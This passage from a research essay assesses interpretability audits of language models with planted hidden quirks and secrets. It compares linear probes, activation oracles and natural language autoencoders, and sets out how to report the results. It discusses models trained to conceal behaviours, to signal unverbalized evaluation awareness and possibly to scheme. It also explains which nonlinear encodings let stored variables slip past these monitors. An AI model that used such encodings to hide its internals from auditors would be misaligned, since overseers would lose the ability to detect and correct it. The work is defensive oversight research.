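A strong quirk could be easier to detect than a weak one, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to make each quirk about equally frequent across methods. Among the OLMo models, for example, the cake quirk appeared in 23 to 31% of relevant answers and the Italian food quirk in 9 to 15%. They then tested several tools, including *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The activations came from prompts unrelated to the quirk. The average accuracy with which an investigator identified the quirk from the oracle's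 answers was:

| Models | Accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

No simple rule explained which training methods made a quirk easy to read. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. The ranking of the methods often changed with the quirk, the tool and the model family. Models trained on synthetic data about submarines were harder to read than models trained on existing text. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only for the cake quirk,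 which was generally hard to read.

These results do not show how the models stored their quirks. Szablewski and colleagues varied the training method and measured whether tools could identify a behaviour, but did not compare linear and nonlinear probes for a known variable. A distilled model may be hard to read because its quirk has only a faint effect on unrelated prompts, even if that effect lies along a single direction. Another possible reason, which Szablewski and colleagues suggest, is that students learn from a teacher's ordinary answers and so do not pick up traces of the unnatural text that the teacher trained on. Most of the paper's strongest results also depended on comparing a model with its version before training, which an auditor may not have.

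A fair comparison of planted and learned encodings would match the networks on task accuracy and on how much the output changes when researchers edit the variable. If one network uses the variable strongly and another barely uses it, a difference in probe accuracy is weak evidence about how each network stores it. The comparison would also use several planting methods for the same code, since a single model's score may reflect an accident of its construction.

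Distillation could also test whether a code depends on its builder. A student of a network with the planted pair (*r*, *rb*) would be trained only on the teacher's outputs, which depend on *b* but don't require it to be encoded nonlinearly. If students with different starting weights mostly stored *b* along a direction, the nonlinear form would have come from the builder. If they repeatedly learned the same nonlinear code, something in the task or the architecture would have to favour it.

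## Deciding what an audit result on a planted encoding shows

When the standard tools miss a planted nonlinear code, how worried their users should be depends on an older dispute about test models, which the AI safety literature often calls *model organisms*. The dispute is mostly about planted behaviours, but its arguments also apply to planted encodings.

### The dispute about realism

One reason to dismiss the result is that ordinary training may not produce nonlinear encodings. Many parts of a transformer read activations linearly, which pushes training towards representing features as directions, and nobody has yet shown that a pretrained language model uses a nonlinear code. Some researchers have also checked whether their linear probes were missing something, and found little. Yang and colleagues kept linear probes for their main experiments because MLP probes raised accuracy without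 changing any conclusion. Garg and Shani concluded that CLIP had lost the spatial relation by the end of the caption, rather than encoded it nonlinearly.

On this view, a planted code mainly tests how ingenious its builder is. Anyone can find an arrangement that a linear probe cannot read, and for a simple probe the result can be predicted from the geometry without running the experiment. An auditor who takes the result too seriously and switches to more flexible decoders will find more variables that the network never computed.

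The opposing view is that a safety test should include bad cases that nobody has yet encountered. The forum post *Three types of model organism* calls models built for this purpose "worst-case". The hope is that these models are strictly harder to deal with than real ones, so that a method that works on them will also work in practice. The lack of natural examples offers little reassurance, because most studies that could have found one used linear tools. Lee and colleagues describe an exception in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, in several languages.

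Future models may also differ from present ones. In *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, a discussion of the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one participant argued that constructed problems are usually better stand-ins for future systems than today's real problems. The participant reasoned that future systems will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming, while current ones mostly lack these properties.

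Critics of planted codes can reply that a code is not a worst case just because it is nonlinear, since its difficulty depends on the tool. An MLP probe, for example, reads the same-sign rule easily but fails on an onion code. One commenter on *Three types of model organism* objected that a test model can show that a failure exists but can never rule failures out. The author replied that any hope of ruling them out has to rest on good reasons for thinking the test is harder than the real case. Nobody seems to have given such reasons for encodings. The other participant in the discussion of proxies was willing to build a test model for a narrow phenomenon that we expect in future models, but doubted that anything else discovered in it would generalise.

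Defenders of worst-case tests can reply that the encoding's geometry determines the outcome only for simple tools. Nobody can predict from the geometry alone whether a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or an investigator with several tools will find a variable stored by the same-sign rule. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* answers the complaint about realism by saying that builders can make their test models very diverse. This helps only if the models differ in ways that affect the tools, such as the encoding, the layer and the planting method, so fifty models that all use the same-sign rule would show little more than five would.

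The two sides are mostly defending different conclusions, so the useful question is which claim an auditor wants the test to support.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a planted code contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can fail | One network that uses the variable, where the tool misses it but finds linearly stored variables | Enough by itself |
| The tool fails on codes that training produces | Failures on networks whose builders did not choose the form of storage | Only as much as its resemblance to a learned code allows |
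| The tool is likely to fail on a given deployed model | Miss rates for linear and nonlinear storage, and the share of relevant variables that this model stores nonlinearly | An estimate of one miss rate |

A puzzle from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, nearly meets the standard for showing that a tool can fail. Entrants had to find the feature that a small text classifier stored in an unusual, nonlinear way. According to *BlueDot Technical AI Safety puzzle submission*, a linear probe on a layer of 64 numbers recovered seven features with about 97 to 100% accuracy, but got the eighth, country, right only 44.5% of the time. The classifier itself got country right 96.4% of the time, so the information was there. The probe was probably not badly trained, since it succeeded on the other seven features.

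Another entrant's solution, *One axis and two features*, explains the arrangement. The classifier encoded two independent features along the same direction, one in the sign of the projection and the other in its size. If the four combinations had projections of −2, −1, 1 and 2, for instance, no single threshold could separate ±2 from ±1. The square of the projection separates them, so a degree-2 probe would succeed.

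A proof can show, without a test model, that a tool can fail. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a trigger scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient test can tell it from randomness. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no probe trained on a feasible number of examples can predict this trigger on new inputs better than by guessing, however flexible the probe is. Ordinary training presumably couldn't learn such a trigger from examples either, for the same reason. The proof therefore establishes a limit on probes, but it doesn't show that training ever produces such a trigger.

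The best evidence for the claim about codes that training produces is still the onion code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. It establishes the claim for linear and MLP probes, but only on one task, and no comparable evidence exists for language models. A planted code can partly substitute for that evidence if it matches a learned code on the points compared earlier. Nonlinear codes can also arise when training rewards a model for escaping a particular reader. These codes are neither planted nor learned unaided, so claims about them need separate evidence.

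Most readers of an audit are interested in the claim about a deployed model, which requires a number that planted tests can't provide.

### How the unknown share drives the answer

Take an invented tool that misses 5% of the secrets a model stores linearly and 80% of those it stores nonlinearly. A secret here is any variable that the auditor needs to find. If a share *s* of all secrets are nonlinear, the tool's overall miss rate is

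0.05 · (1 − *s*) + 0.80 · *s* = 0.05 + 0.75*s*.

| Share of secrets stored nonlinearly | Overall miss rate | Share of missed secrets that are nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 6% | 9.5% | 51% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |

If 1% of secrets are nonlinear, the high miss rate on planted codes adds less than one percentage point to the overall miss rate. If 20% are, the overall miss rate is four times the rate in a test on linear secrets alone. The last column gives some support for worst-case tests, because nonlinear secrets always make up a larger share of missed secrets than of all secrets.

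The share of secrets that are nonlinear also affects which improvement is more useful. Halving the misses on nonlinear secrets would help more than halving the misses on linear ones once more than about 6% of secrets are nonlinear.

Planting more codes does not solve the problem, because the auditor has to know something about the share before deciding whether a larger test is worth the time. Suppose the figure of 80% comes from a test in which the tool missed 8 of 10 planted secrets. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate then runs from about 44% to 97%. With a share of 1%, the overall miss rate would be between 5.4% and 5.9% across that whole interval, so a more precise estimate would hardly matter. With a share of 20%, it would be between about 13% and 23%.

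Nobody has a good estimate of the share for any language model. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, 5 of 72 cases were MLP-only, and if the share were that 7%, the invented tool would have a miss rate of about 10%. But that comparison didn't include an ordinary linear probe, so the true share could be zero. The share could also be higher among secrets than among the simple tasks tested there, if a network stores its secrets for a long time and rarely reads them.

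An audit also uses more than one tool. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. In its tests, the investigators that did best used tools that only prompt the model, without looking at its activations. How a model stores a secret doesn't directly affect these tools. If they caught half of what the invented tool misses, a 20% miss rate would fall to 10%.

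### When the tool passes

Conversely, one success does not show that a tool handles nonlinear codes in general. A degree-2 probe reads the same-sign rule and the BlueDot arrangement perfectly, but it fails on the packing code and cannot peel the layers of an onion code. An auditor who had planted only the same-sign rule would have approved the probe despite these failures.

A tool can also pass without reading the planted encoding. It may instead find a linear copy that the builder forgot to remove, or other traces left by the planting. *Your model organisms might be fried* describes test models whose hidden behaviours show up in the completions they rank highest. An investigator with a tool that returned these completions detected 73% of the behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. According to the post, future deceptive models would not reveal their behaviours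 this way, so a tool's success on the test models may be misleading.

Damage from planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the test models built by Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens recovered the planted quirk better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU scores (correlation 0.76). This is only a correlation over a small set, but it suggests that a linear readout might fail because training damaged the model. An auditor who saw only the failure might wrongly conclude that the quirk was encoded nonlinearly.

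Success on models with planted behaviours also may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words. Each tool was chosen because it had helped investigators in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours. The new tests used behaviours that had turned up in ordinary use, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names. An investigator had to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

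Investigators who could query one of the tools did no better than those who only read the transcript. This held for every tool, across two target models and three families of investigator. The result doesn't point to nonlinear storage, because the tools' answers usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The new task also differed from the earlier tests in more than the origin of the behaviour. Still, the earlier successes would have led people to expect too much of the tools on this task.

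### Do language-model readers escape the linear limit?

An activation oracle is a full language model, with many nonlinear layers between the activation and its answer, so it isn't restricted to reading directions. In principle, it could decode the same-sign rule or even an onion code. Natural language autoencoders are similarly unrestricted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that their method can use any text, whereas a sparse autoencoder is limited to its dictionary.

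However, one kind of nonlinear code is invisible to both designs. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation **v** into the oracle by adding it to the activation **h** of a placeholder word:

**h**_new = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖.

Here ‖**v**‖ is the length of **v**. Dividing by it gives every inserted activation the same length relative to **h**. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise rescale all activations to length one. If a model stored a variable only in the total length of its activations, rescaling would remove that variable before either reader received the activations.

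For other codes, what the reader can decode depends on what it learned in training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after an activation. If the activations in these examples contained no nonlinear codes, training did not reward the oracle for learning to decode them.

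An oracle has the advantage of starting as a copy of the model it reads. If that model's later layers decode a nonlinear code, the oracle may inherit the decoder. But it may lose this advantage when the code is planted. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on an original model and then applied them to versions of that model with extra training. If the extra training created both the code and its decoder, the oracle would have neither. It could therefore do worse on a planted code than on a learned code with the same geometry.

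Building the oracle from the altered model might restore the decoder, but *Activation oracles significantly underperform* found that oracles trained from a model that already has a quirk rarely identify the quirk.

No published study seems to have tested an activation oracle on a variable known to be encoded nonlinearly. Existing tests use planted secrets, but how the models store them is unknown. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such tool 52%. The oracle's higher scores could come from reading nonlinear codes or from reading directions that the other tools handled badly.

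Natural language autoencoders leave the same question open. Investigators using one found the root cause of a planted misalignment even without access to the training data, a condition in which sparse autoencoders did not help. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues link that failure to the sparse autoencoders' training text, which never mentioned the relevant concept, so the failure is not evidence of a nonlinear code. The natural language autoencoders captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, so they could miss a code that accounts for little of it.

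In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing test, because their planted variable changes from prompt to prompt. They trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised that someone was evaluating it, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into words, and activation oracles, but none was consistently better than chance.

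That result doesn't show whether the variable was encoded nonlinearly. Donnelly and colleagues built all the tools on the original model so that none would be fitted to the symbol's new meaning. A linear probe trained on the symbol itself might have succeeded.

An oracle's failure to read information is weak evidence that the information is stored nonlinearly, because oracles also miss information that a linear probe can read. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such failures for particular concepts in oracles that had received further training.

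Activation oracles' successes need checking too. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes came from *text inversion*, in which the oracle recovers words near the activation and paraphrases them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw scores shift by up to 10% in either direction when they reworded a question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer also doesn't show how certain the oracle is. Better training has helped only a little so far. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the method in four ways and made oracles easier to use, but described the gains in capability as marginal.

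A fairly simple direct test would be to plant the same variable in two copies of a model, once along a direction and once by the same-sign rule, and match the copies on how strongly the variable affects the output. Researchers would then ask an oracle about the variable in both copies, and in a third copy that lacks it. If the oracle failed only on the nonlinear copy, they could train it on several other nonlinear codes and test it again on the original one. Success would suggest that the oracle had first failed because it lacked the right training data rather than the capacity.

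### What a report should disclose

A report on a test with a planted encoding should give readers enough information to judge which of the three claims it supports:

1. State the claim and the kind of evidence for it. The checklist in *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, asks authors to label each main claim as behavioural, functional or causal, and to say what their definition leaves out.
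2. Give the code as a formula, with the layer, the channels and the planting method. Say whether a linear copy remains at any layer.
3. Show by intervention that the network uses the planted variable, and say which later layers decode it.
4. Describe the condition of the model after planting. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring its general abilities and how natural its outputs and activations look, as well as how often it shows the planted behaviour. All 11 earlier papers in their comparison reported the behaviour's frequency, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.
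5. List the auditor's resources. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (2026) measures these by the number of hidden layers available, the number of queries to each model and the number of parameters in the probe. Access matters especially here, since an auditor who sees only the last few layers may receive the variable after the network has already decoded it.
6. Include the same variable stored along a direction, and a model without the variable. For a language-model reader, also vary the wording of the question.
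7. Report the number of models and random seeds, with separate miss rates and confidence intervals for each code. Include failed attempts to plant a code, since they say something about how easily training reaches it.
8. Give the overall miss rate for several possible shares of nonlinear secrets, and say whether any evidence favours one of them.

If the invented tool's miss rates came from 100 secrets of each kind, its report could read: "The tool missed 5 of 100 secrets stored along directions and 80 of 100 stored by the same-sign rule in the same model. We tried no other nonlinear code. If both kinds of secret were as easy to find in a deployed model as ours were, the overall miss rate would be 5.75% with 1% of the secrets nonlinear, and 20% with 20% nonlinear. We have no estimate of the nonlinear share."
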